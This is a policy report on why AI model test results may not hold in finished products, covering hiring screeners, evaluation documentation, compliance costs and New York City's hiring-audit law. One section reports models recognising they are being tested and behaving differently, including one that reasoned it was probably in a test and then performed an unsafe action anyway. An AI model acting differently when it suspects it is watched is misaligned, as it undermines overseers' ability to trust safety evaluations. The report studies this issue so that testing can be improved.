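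The researchers measured bias by how much the negativity of a description changed with the supposed audience. Five of the six models showed more bias when the audience was identified in the system prompt than when it was identified in the user's message. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

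In each of 40 scenarios, the models also ranked four cases by priority, such as four patients waiting for an organ. In five of the six models, information about the user changed the ranking more when it was in the system prompt. The user's identity should not have affected the ranking.

The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message did not, so the position of the information may not explain the whole difference. But the experiment shows that a sentence or two of hidden text can change how a model describes people and ranks their needs. A vendor that adds "our clients are traditional family firms" to its screener's instructions therefore has a reason to repeat its bias tests.

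System prompts don't explain everything that changes in a product. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of the chatbots' system prompts to their API tests, the typical gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The circulating versions may have been incomplete, or other parts of the products may have mattered more.

### Connected data and filters

A product can also give the model information that it didn't have during testing. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show live vote counts from the Associated Press and polling place details from Democracy Works. A test of the model alone can't show whether the product gives the right polling place, because the answer depends on Democracy Works' data and on whether the software retrieves the right entry. The résumé screener similarly depends on the program that extracts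 text from applicants' files.

Filters, which block or alter some inputs and outputs, can make a product safer than its model, so a bad test result for the model can overstate the danger to users. If a developer tests its chatbot with the filters on and a vendor builds on the same model without them, the test results understate the danger to the vendor's users.

A test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good led to a dispute over whether results from a developer interface hold in the finished product. "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (NPR, November 2026) reports that in October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive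 because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had found comparable results on the web version.

Both statements can be true if the safeguards were inactive but would have made little difference. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in general, and anyone who tests an API and draws conclusions about a chatbot should check the chatbot too. The testers say they did, so the interface probably doesn't explain most of Claude's errors. The average gap that Wang and colleagues found is also far too small to explain them, though they didn't ask about voting and some of their gaps were much larger.

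### Silent updates

A test result can also become outdated even if the vendor changes nothing, because model developers sometimes update a model and keep its name. If the vendor tested its screener in March and the developer changed the model in April, the March result applies only to the earlier version of the product. The vendor can reduce this risk by choosing a model version with a date in its name, if the developer offers one and keeps it unchanged.

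Updates can change a product during a test. During States United's study of answers to voters' questions, *AI and Elections*, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. The change was uneven across topics and seemed more pronounced for elections. An average over the whole period would have combined results from two different products.

### When models recognise a test

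Advanced models can sometimes detect that a prompt comes from a test, and they may then behave differently from the way they do in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that, during a web research test, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated and correctly guessed which benchmark was being used. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. This only requires a model's output to depend on signs of a test, not that the model be conscious.

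A model can behave better or worse in a test than in the finished product. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they detect a test, since they may detect one without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its own tests. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing this suspicion. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is better evidence that the suspicion affects behavior than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the suspicion and observed the effect.

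*SayDo* (2026), a newer study of models that control robots, found that models with visible reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 19% of dangerous tasks when they gave a single answer, and in 6% when they controlled a robot over several steps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would substantially understate how often it acts unsafely in real use.

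But the difference could also arise because obviously dangerous tasks are easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse. *SayDo* also found no systematic influence of test recognition on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the correct response was to refuse, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

The problem is probably smaller for the résumé screener, because a test résumé looks much like a real one. A hundred pairs that differ only in the applicant's name might still reveal that it is a test, so the vendor should mix them with ordinary résumés and submit them one at a time.

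### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 5% chance of making at least one in a five-step test and about a 40% chance in a 50-step job. A short test can therefore make an agent look much safer than it will be in a longer job.

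An agent's task may also matter more than its model. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared 182 runs of Claude Sonnet with 19 runs of the smaller Claude Haiku. Both models broke safety rules in 60% of data-handling runs and in every run that involved research communications. In system administration and debugging, they did so in 0% to 5% of runs. This fits the idea that the task and the available tools cause most violations, but 19 Haiku runs are too few to establish it. If the pattern holds, a vendor that gives its agent a new task will need to test it again, even if the model stays the same.

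The people around an agent can affect how well it performs as well. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices. After a first attempt lost money, the company improved the models and controls, and the agent did much better there. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The test in Anthropic's offices had involved real customers and products, but its results didn't hold with a different group of people.

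An agent can also change during use. Reed and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes that build up as an agent interacts with its surroundings, and note that an agent may bring in other agents that its owner never chose. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on testing before sale, which works best for products whose risks stay fairly stable. For agents, these tests need to run for about as long as the real job, and monitoring after launch matters more.

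### Which results carry over

No study has compared all these properties across many products, so the following table is an inference from the experiments above and from how the products work.

| Property | How well a model's result probably carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Well, if the test finds it | The knowledge stays in the model even if a filter hides it |
| Raw ability | Well for large differences between models, badly for small ones | Tools and instructions can outweigh a small lead |
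| Refusal of harmful requests | Badly after further training | Fine-tuning often weakens it |
| Fairness | Badly | It depends on instructions, training examples and who applies |
| Accuracy on a local task | Badly | It depends on local data and on what counts as a mistake |
| Safe behaviour as an agent | Badly | It depends on the task, the tools and the people involved |

A test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability is more likely to hold in the finished product than one showing that it lacks the ability. If a developer finds that its model can explain how to make a nerve agent, every vendor has reason to worry, because users may get past the filters. If the developer finds that the model can't break into a computer, a vendor that connects it to hacking tools can't rely on that result. The European code reduces this problem by requiring developers to test models with the tools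 they are likely to have, but developers have to guess which tools vendors will add.

### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would examine the same model in many products. A regulator could choose 60 products at random, across several developers and kinds of use, from those built on models that had passed a particular test. The developers would confirm the exact version of the model in each product, which outside researchers can't do by themselves.

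The testers would run the same cases on the original model, then again after each addition: further training, the vendor's instructions, connected tools and data, and filters. This would show which addition changed the results. They would also mix the test cases with ordinary work to make the tests harder to recognise, let agents complete whole jobs, and compare the test results with what happened to real users over the following months.

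The most important figure for each property is the share of products that fail after their model has passed. If none of the 60 products failed, the rule of three would put the true share below about 5%, and a legislator could reasonably let vendors rely on the developer's test for that property. If 15 failed, vendors would have to test for it themselves.

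## Whether downstream firms can test: information, skill and money

When a model developer's results don't hold in the finished product, the vendor or the employer has to test again. Either firm may lack information about the product, the skill to design a test and interpret the results, or the money to pay for one. A supplier can provide the missing information in a document. A firm without the skill can hire someone who has it, but only if it has the money and knows it needs the help.

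### How far a firm can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit on how much of its supply chain a firm can see the *accountability horizon*. A firm usually knows the companies it has contracts with, but may know little about a company one or two steps further away, even if its product depends on that company. The employer knows who sells the résumé screener and perhaps whose model it uses, but probably doesn't know which service turns scanned résumés into text. The model developer's view is limited too, because AI services do few checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do.

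Hopkins and colleagues express the same idea mathematically. A firm knows its suppliers up to *m* steps away, and anything that happens between suppliers beyond that point is a hidden interaction. For example, the vendor might buy a model from one company and résumés for testing it from another, without knowing that both companies got their data from the same broker. The model may then have been trained on the test résumés, which would inflate the screener's score.

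A supply chain can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a camera system that calls a second company's face recognition service only when it detects a face. Similarly, a scanned résumé may pass through a text recognition service that a typed one doesn't need. An employer that tests only typed résumés would then miss a service that affects some applicants. If scanned résumés get strange scores, the employer may struggle to tell which company caused the fault.

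In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to map the network from public documents. They started with 36 providers of large models and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model read more than 13,000 articles, press releases and other pages and extracted the relationships between organisations. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status and couldn't check the other four.

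Some of these ties would be hard to guess from a contract. According to one entry, ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, so a ByteDance customer could have depended on OpenAI without dealing with it directly.

The network is also highly concentrated. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80% of the ties between companies and 85% of the ties concerning models. Although 1,204 companies have ties concerning models, these ties are as concentrated as if about 28 companies held equal shares of them. These figures count reported relationships rather than sales. Some of the concentration may come from the method, because the search began with large providers. Small vendors are probably missing, since the search relied on public, mostly English pages and the filter removed organisations that appeared fewer than three times.

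Concentration among model developers weakens a small vendor's position when it asks them for information. The vendor's whole product depends on the developer, which has many other customers and, as Cobbe and colleagues note, usually offers small ones a standard contract. But concentration could make a regulator's job easier, because better documents from a few dozen companies would help the vendors of thousands of products.

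### How explanations go wrong on the way down

Information can also become less accurate as firms pass it along. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool built from several companies' components, such as separate programs to recognise text, extract the relevant facts and predict a candidate's quality. They asked what happens if the law requires an explanation of each decision but no company can examine the whole tool.

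In this study, an explanation lists how much the final score would change with a slight change in each fact about an applicant. A company with access to every component can estimate these effects directly by altering an application many times and watching the score, but a company that sees only its own component has to multiply its estimate by those its suppliers send. If an extra year in payroll raises a supplier's experience rating by half a point, and each point of that rating adds four to the final score, the extra year adds two points to the final score.

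Each supplier's estimate contains some error. For components arranged in a line, and under simplifying assumptions such as smooth models and independent random errors, Hopkins and colleagues prove that

final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) · e + C₄ · (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

Here *d* is the number of components, *e* is the expected squared error in the first component's explanation, and C₃ and C₄ depend on the models and the size of the errors. With *e* = 1, C₃ = 2 and C₄ = 1, the limit is 1 for one component, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four. The actual error can be smaller, but the researchers show the limit is tight.

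Simulations with small neural networks gave similar results. The longer the chain and the more suppliers each component had, the less the combined explanation resembled the direct one. Someone who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about their application to get a different result. The payroll applicant, for example, might take an evening course when a clearer job title would have been enough.

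The simulations used invented data and didn't include language models. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that any information passed along a chain needs the same care. That seems reasonable, but a warning about a model's weaknesses is more likely to disappear because somebody leaves it out than because of random error.

The vendor could avoid the problem by sending altered applications through the whole chain, but explaining a single score can take hundreds or thousands of queries. If each query cost one cent, for example, scoring 240 applicants would cost €2.40, but explaining every score with 1,000 queries each would cost €2,400.

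### What the documents leave out

The EU requires model developers to give downstream firms some documentation, and many developers also publish test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. Usually the missing setting was the maximum length of the answer or the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Results for agents always lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

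The collection had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average.

A vendor also has few ways to check a score against another source. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold just over half the time.

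Background information was scarce too. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, though that figure probably understates how much exists. Much of the background comes from a separate set of benchmark descriptions, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Details that a developer published elsewhere may also count as missing if they never reached the collection.

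An *evaluation card* collects the available facts about a test result and shows which are missing. It shows who reported the score, whether somebody could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is and whether other results are comparable. It also identifies exactly what the score measures. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is actually its accuracy on one advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. A summary view gives the main caveats in plain language for readers unfamiliar with technical terms such as "temperature setting".

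These cards would help the vendor choose a model, but they cover models and benchmarks rather than finished products. The vendor could write a similar card for its screener, with the model version, the instructions, the cut-off, the source of the test résumés, any cases it left out and the results for different groups.

A vendor may not pass on an important fact. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an outside assessment of a recruitment tool for a municipality. The tool interviewed candidates by chat, scored their answers and ranked the candidates. Recruiters could see every question, answer and score. But the vendor sometimes sent interviews to human assessors instead of scoring them with AI, and the tool didn't show recruiters which interviews humans had assessed.

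The scoring models scored each answer separately, while the human assessors saw the whole interview and could pick up more clues about a candidate's background. The vendor's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models. Those tests didn't cover the human assessors' scores, though a recruiter could easily have assumed they did.

Contracts could close some of these gaps. The employer might ask the vendor to disclose known faults, name the model version, give notice before changing it and allow tests with made-up résumés. But that contract binds only the vendor. For the employer to learn about changes to the model, the vendor needs a similar promise from the model developer. The EU's rules on written agreements help the vendor get that promise, but they don't give the employer a matching right against the vendor.

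Software contracts have often protected the seller instead. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists terms of service that customers accept with a click as one way software companies avoid responsibility. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each firm contributes, knows, controls and could prevent. Under that approach, a vendor that knew of a fault and kept quiet couldn't pass all the blame to the employer that trusted its documents.

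### One classifier, several honest scores

A shortage of skill is harder to notice than a missing document, because a poor test still produces a number. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much that number depends on choices a beginner might not think about. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to the British prime minister, from 1997 to 2008, into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so she could count how often the model agreed with the coders.

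She compared eight set-ups that an organisation could reasonably choose. The standard one gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing between them and six examples. Two left out the examples, and one of those also left out the rule. Two asked the model to reason before it answered. The other three mentioned the historical period, mentioned the MP's party or let the model reply in free text.

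The set-ups agreed with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the 1,200 questions. Chance alone could move each figure by about 2.6 points either way, and Yorke found no statistically significant difference between any two set-ups. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have treated them as equivalent.

Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups. In March 2006, for example, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five set-ups labelled the question as law and crime, while the other three set-ups labelled it as social welfare. Both labels are defensible, but the choice affects how much attention Parliament seems to have paid to each subject. The same five topics were the most common under every set-up, but three set-ups ranked international affairs above government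 operations and the others ranked it below.

In hiring, two versions of a screener could be equally accurate but reject different people, so an applicant's chances might depend on whether the vendor put examples in the screener's instructions.

Some of the variation has nothing to do with the set-up. When Yorke ran the standard set-up five times without changing anything, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. Two of these runs disagreed on 2.8% of labels on average, while the standard set-up and each alternative disagreed on between 5.0% and 11.6%. She made the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment and hadn't fixed the model version, so an update to the model may explain part of that difference.

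Reported accuracy also depended on which questions Yorke counted. The standard set-up scored 69.6% on all the questions. When she dropped those on which the eight set-ups disagreed, 908 remained and the score rose to 79.0%, although no label had changed. Dropping them also removed half of the questions about public lands, which changed the mix of subjects in the test.

She then tried a rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer. The software extracted a score meant to indicate the model's confidence from its output, and flagged every answer that scored below 0.99. Under the standard set-up, it flagged 36.0% of the answers, and 83.6% of the answers it didn't flag were correct.

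A deployer could honestly report this classifier's accuracy as 69.6%, 79.0% or 83.6%. The first figure covers the whole job, the second covers the questions on which the set-ups agreed, and the third covers the work left after people take over more than a third of it. A British government testing framework gives an example threshold under which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If a department similarly required 80% accuracy, the classifier would fail on the first two figures and pass on the third. The report would mislead only if it left out how the department had arrived at the number, and a manager without training in statistics might not know to ask.

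The share of answers flagged by the review rule also varied widely under other set-ups, from 0.9% to 41.0%. The lowest figure came from a set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In that set-up, 68.7% of the unflagged answers were correct, compared with 68.5% of all answers, so the rule made almost no difference. Part of the cause may be technical, because the software could take the score from a point before the model had given its final answer. An employer without data scientists would see only that very few answers needed checking, and could mistake that for a good result.

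Disagreement between set-ups, if the deployer doesn't hide it, helps identify questions for a person to check. Yorke's figures imply that the standard set-up was right on only about 40% of the disputed questions. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right, because the set-ups used the same model and could share its mistakes. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one, though the human coders may have been wrong in some of these cases.

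The experiment covered one task and one model from 2024. A newer model might vary less, but a deployer would have to run the same kind of test to find out.

### What official guidance leaves to the deployer

Yorke then examined whether official documents would lead an organisation to make these checks. She analysed 19 documents from British public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, including laws, guidance and strategies current in late October 2026. AI assistants helped classify the passages, and she checked each entry against the source.

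Both groups of documents call for organisations to test AI, monitor it and have people review its output, but largely leave the choice of measures and pass marks to the organisation. A guide that the British audit office wrote with five others recommends running the same prompt several times, but doesn't specify how to measure agreement between the outputs or what to do about each difference. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently but doesn't name a measure of consistency either.

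Yorke found no consistent expectation that organisations report how many individual answers change between set-ups, or how many mistakes the set-ups share. The relevant passages don't address the rise in accuracy that comes from leaving out disputed cases, or require anyone to check whether a conclusion, such as the ranking of topics, holds when the set-up changes. They call for meaningful human review, but someone still needs to examine how the software selects answers for review. A British template for publishing information about government AI lets organisations leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

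These gaps don't prove that the guidance is too loose, because a hospital and a tax office need different tests, and a broad duty may cover a check that the document doesn't mention. However, freedom to choose a test helps only an organisation that can choose well. The documents refer to training and support, but Yorke couldn't tell from them whether organisations have enough staff, time or expertise. She proposes a short record of the model version and set-up, the excluded cases, the shared disagreements, the review rule, the person responsible and anything nobody tested.

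A deployer can also hire someone with the skill it lacks. The municipality in Brännström and colleagues' case did so. The assessors interviewed 14 people and diagrammed how information moved through the tool and the hiring process. They noticed that recruiters could inspect scores but not edit them, which made it easier to accept the AI's ranking than to question it. Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines. Other deployers may get less from the same exercise, because the municipality was a large organisation that wanted the assessment, and one of the paper's three authors co-owned the auditing firm.

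### What it costs to comply

Much of the argument about the AI Act's cost goes back to one study, which the European Commission published in April 2021 with its first draft of the law. The research institute CEPS wrote the study with two consulting firms. The study put the cost of compliance at 17% of total investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice about the study. It estimated the yearly labour cost for one AI product at about €29,277. Together, the two figures imply that the product cost about €170,000 to develop.

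The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, soon published a much higher figure, writing that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021) replied that this misrepresented its numbers. It had estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The think tank's figure probably came from adding a year's maintenance to the top of that range, which gives €401,400.

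The two sides disagreed mainly about which firms would have to pay for such a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of the official assessment because most companies making AI already had one, and they thought including it would be "misleading". CEPS added that only firms starting from nothing would pay the full amount, and that the cost would fall for later products. This is convincing for makers of medical devices, which have long needed such a system, but less so for a young company that sells hiring software.

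Later figures come from firms that would do the assessments or pay for them. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is a certification company's price list for the outside assessments that some high-risk systems need, though BSI was not yet authorised to do them. For a small applicant with one site, BSI charges €6,535 to apply, €2,390 a day to examine quality management, and €4,356 a day, for at least three days, to examine the product's documentation, data and models. If the quality management takes four days, the first year costs about €32,000 including the lowest annual fee, or €27,000 after the 15% discount for small firms. The vendor of the résumé screener may assess itself, so it doesn't have to pay these fees.

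Bauer Group's undated planning guide, *Effort assessment*, estimates 268 to 536 hours of work for a high-risk system. Its other figures imply a rate of €120 an hour, which makes the total about €32,000 to €64,000. The estimate includes only 40 to 80 hours for quality management, or €4,800 to €9,600. CEPS's lowest figure for a new quality management system is twenty times the top of that range, so the two estimates must be for very different systems.

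| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2021 study | A year's labour for one AI product | About €29,277 | Leaves out a new quality management system |
| CEPS | New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | The firm has no such system |
| BSI | Outside assessment, first year | About €27,000 for a small firm | Seven days' work; excludes the firm's own preparation |
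| Bauer Group | Work on one high-risk system | About €32,000–64,000 | €120 an hour; light quality management |

None of these estimates covers testing alone. Much of the money pays for documents and procedures, which a firm could complete without running a demanding test. All of the estimates are for the system's developer, so they are of little use for estimating what the employer would spend.

### What it costs to run the tests

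Running 240 old applications through the résumé screener in eight set-ups, five times each, takes 9,600 queries, which cost €96 at one cent per query. Staff time costs more. If two staff members each spend five minutes on every application, they need 40 hours, which costs €1,600 at €40 an hour. Many employers with 600 staff could afford that. The more likely obstacle is that nobody there knows how to plan the test or realises that one is necessary.

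Agents can cost far more to test. Suppose the vendor replaces its screener with an agent that reads applications, emails candidates and books interviews. Each run might need 100 queries and leave a record that takes a person 15 minutes to check. Running 300 tasks five times each would cost €1,500 for computing and €15,000 for 375 hours of checking. Testing eight set-ups would cost €12,000 for computing and €120,000 for people. The vendor would also have to build a fake mailbox and calendar so that the agent doesn't write to real applicants.

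These prices are invented, and real ones are hard to work out from published results. The agent results that Reuel and colleagues collected didn't include the limits on a run, so a reader can't tell how much work the agent was allowed to do. The vendor could save money by having software flag suspicious runs and asking people to read only those and a random sample of the rest. The vendor would then need to check that the software flags the right runs, because flagging can fail badly, as Yorke's review rule shows.

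### Small firms and large ones

A large vendor can spread these costs over more customers, as it can the price of a test. Bauer Group's guide rules out selling a system in the EU if compliance would cost more than 15% of the system's three-year contribution margin, which is roughly sales revenue minus direct costs. At the guide's estimate of €32,000 to €64,000 for compliance, a product needs a margin of at least €214,000 to €429,000 over three years. A vendor with 20 customers would need a margin of €3,600 to €7,100 a year from each. The guide also rules out EU sales of any high-risk system that needs an outside assessment.

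The large vendor is also more likely to have a quality management system already, and it can employ someone who understands why 79.0% and 69.6% may both be figures for the same product. Model developers have more reason to answer a large vendor's questions, too. Discounts such as BSI's reduce the small vendor's fees by up to a fifth, but they don't reduce the hours its own staff spend on preparation.

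### What could relieve each shortage

Law can help most with missing information, because somebody already has much of it on file. A legislator could require a vendor that advertises a test result to publish the model version, the settings, the excluded cases and the name of the tester. It could also give employers the right to learn about known faults and changes to the model. These rules would cost little compared with a new quality management system, but they wouldn't reveal faults that nobody has found or problems that arise when several firms' components interact.

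Shared tools could relieve part of the skill shortage. A regulator or trade association could offer a program that runs every case under several set-ups, lists the disputed cases and always reports the number of cases left out alongside any accuracy figure. Someone who knows payroll would still have to judge the résumés and decide which mistakes matter. For unusual products, a deployer would also need a testing expert, which is why Singapore's pilot matched deployers with testing firms.

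Cheaper computing would reduce the total cost only a little, because most of the money in both examples goes to people. AI can take over some of their work. Yorke used AI assistants to help write her analysis code, and Cen and colleagues had a model read thousands of documents, too many for a small team to read by hand. But an AI grader that uses the same model as the product may make the same mistakes, so a person should check a sample of the grades.

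An experiment could show which kind of help matters most. A regulator could recruit 240 downstream firms, including many small ones, and give each the same screener with several faults built in. Researchers would randomly assign 30 firms to each of the eight possible combinations of full documentation, a testing program and two days with an expert, from none of these to all three. They would record the hours and money each firm spent and which faults it found.

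With 120 firms on each side of every comparison, the experiment could probably detect a rise from 50% to 68% in the share of firms that found a particular fault. If documentation alone produced that rise, a law requiring it would be an inexpensive first step. If small employers missed the faults even with all three kinds of help, legislators would have good reason to make the vendor or an outside body responsible for testing, and to ask employers only for their past job applications and their knowledge of the job.

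## Whether mandatory tests work: New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission bias audits of some hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Because the duty falls on deployers, the law shows what happens when employers must arrange tests of products they bought from someone else.

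### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its rules. An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

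If the employer with the résumé screener were in New York, the law would cover the screener, because the employer rejects everyone below 70 on the score alone. If its recruiters read every résumé and gave the score no more weight than work experience, the law probably would not cover it.

A covered employer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer can't use the tool if the last audit is more than a year old. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Black women. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. The employer then posts a summary of the results on the employment pages of its website.

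The employer must also give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer has to provide a different procedure only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability, although DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by asking for one. Candidates not covered by such a law may have no alternative to the tool except to apply elsewhere.

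Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a single violation at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day.

No audit result counts as a fail. The department has told employers they don't have to act on the result, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

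### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants that the tool advances. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its *impact ratio*. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

That is the threshold of the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb under which American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a procedure works against a group. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, and it doesn't account for chance. A fair tool that advanced 45% of both men and women on average would produce a gap of ten or more people in samples of this size about one time in six.

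Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 50 more people applied and the employer doesn't know their sex. The auditor reports how many there were but leaves them out of the ratio. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 40/150, or about 0.27, if the tool rejected them all, to 90/150, or 0.6, if it advanced them all. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

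Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use this method to show how much missing data could matter. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants of unknown sex or race,

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The range would also narrow if auditors reported how many of the unknown applicants the tool advanced. If it had advanced 20 of the 50, the women's ratio could only be between about 0.62 and 1, again with the men's rate held fixed. The law doesn't require auditors to report this number, although the employer should have it on file.

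For tools that give scores, like the résumé screener, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. But employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but a recruiter reads only the résumés that score at least 70, which come from 20 men and 10 women. The published impact ratio would be 1, but the ratio at the employer's cut-off would be 0.5.

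### Employers that published nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The students could not tell whether the employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its recruiters don't give the score enough weight for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases like this, where an outsider can't determine whether an employer has complied. The share of covered employers that met the duty to post an audit could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted one, and the websites gave the students no way to narrow that range.

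Some employers may not have heard of the law, or may have been waiting for an auditor. Others may have emailed their notices to candidates or put the audit on an obscure page. Some may have done the audit but withheld the result, because someone could use a poor ratio to sue them for discrimination. Such a suit can cost far more than the city's fines, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish their results.

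The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, which makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that the earlier study found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct audit reports, and that 96% of them were above 0.8. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure, or employers with less fair tools didn't publish their results.

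### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, roughly one for each tool and job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover all of that software.

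At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That is compatible with the 96% in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios. If one ratio in 25 fell below 0.8, an audit with 18 independent ratios would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the comparisons that produced low ratios, a non-white group advanced at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

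Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than with complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could change the impact ratios and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of them could have been below 0.8. A published ratio above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8, though these percentages don't estimate how many tools are biased.

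Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit. One auditor produced the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on sex, so this audit could not have found a bias in the real tool. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society had understood the law to be about how these systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

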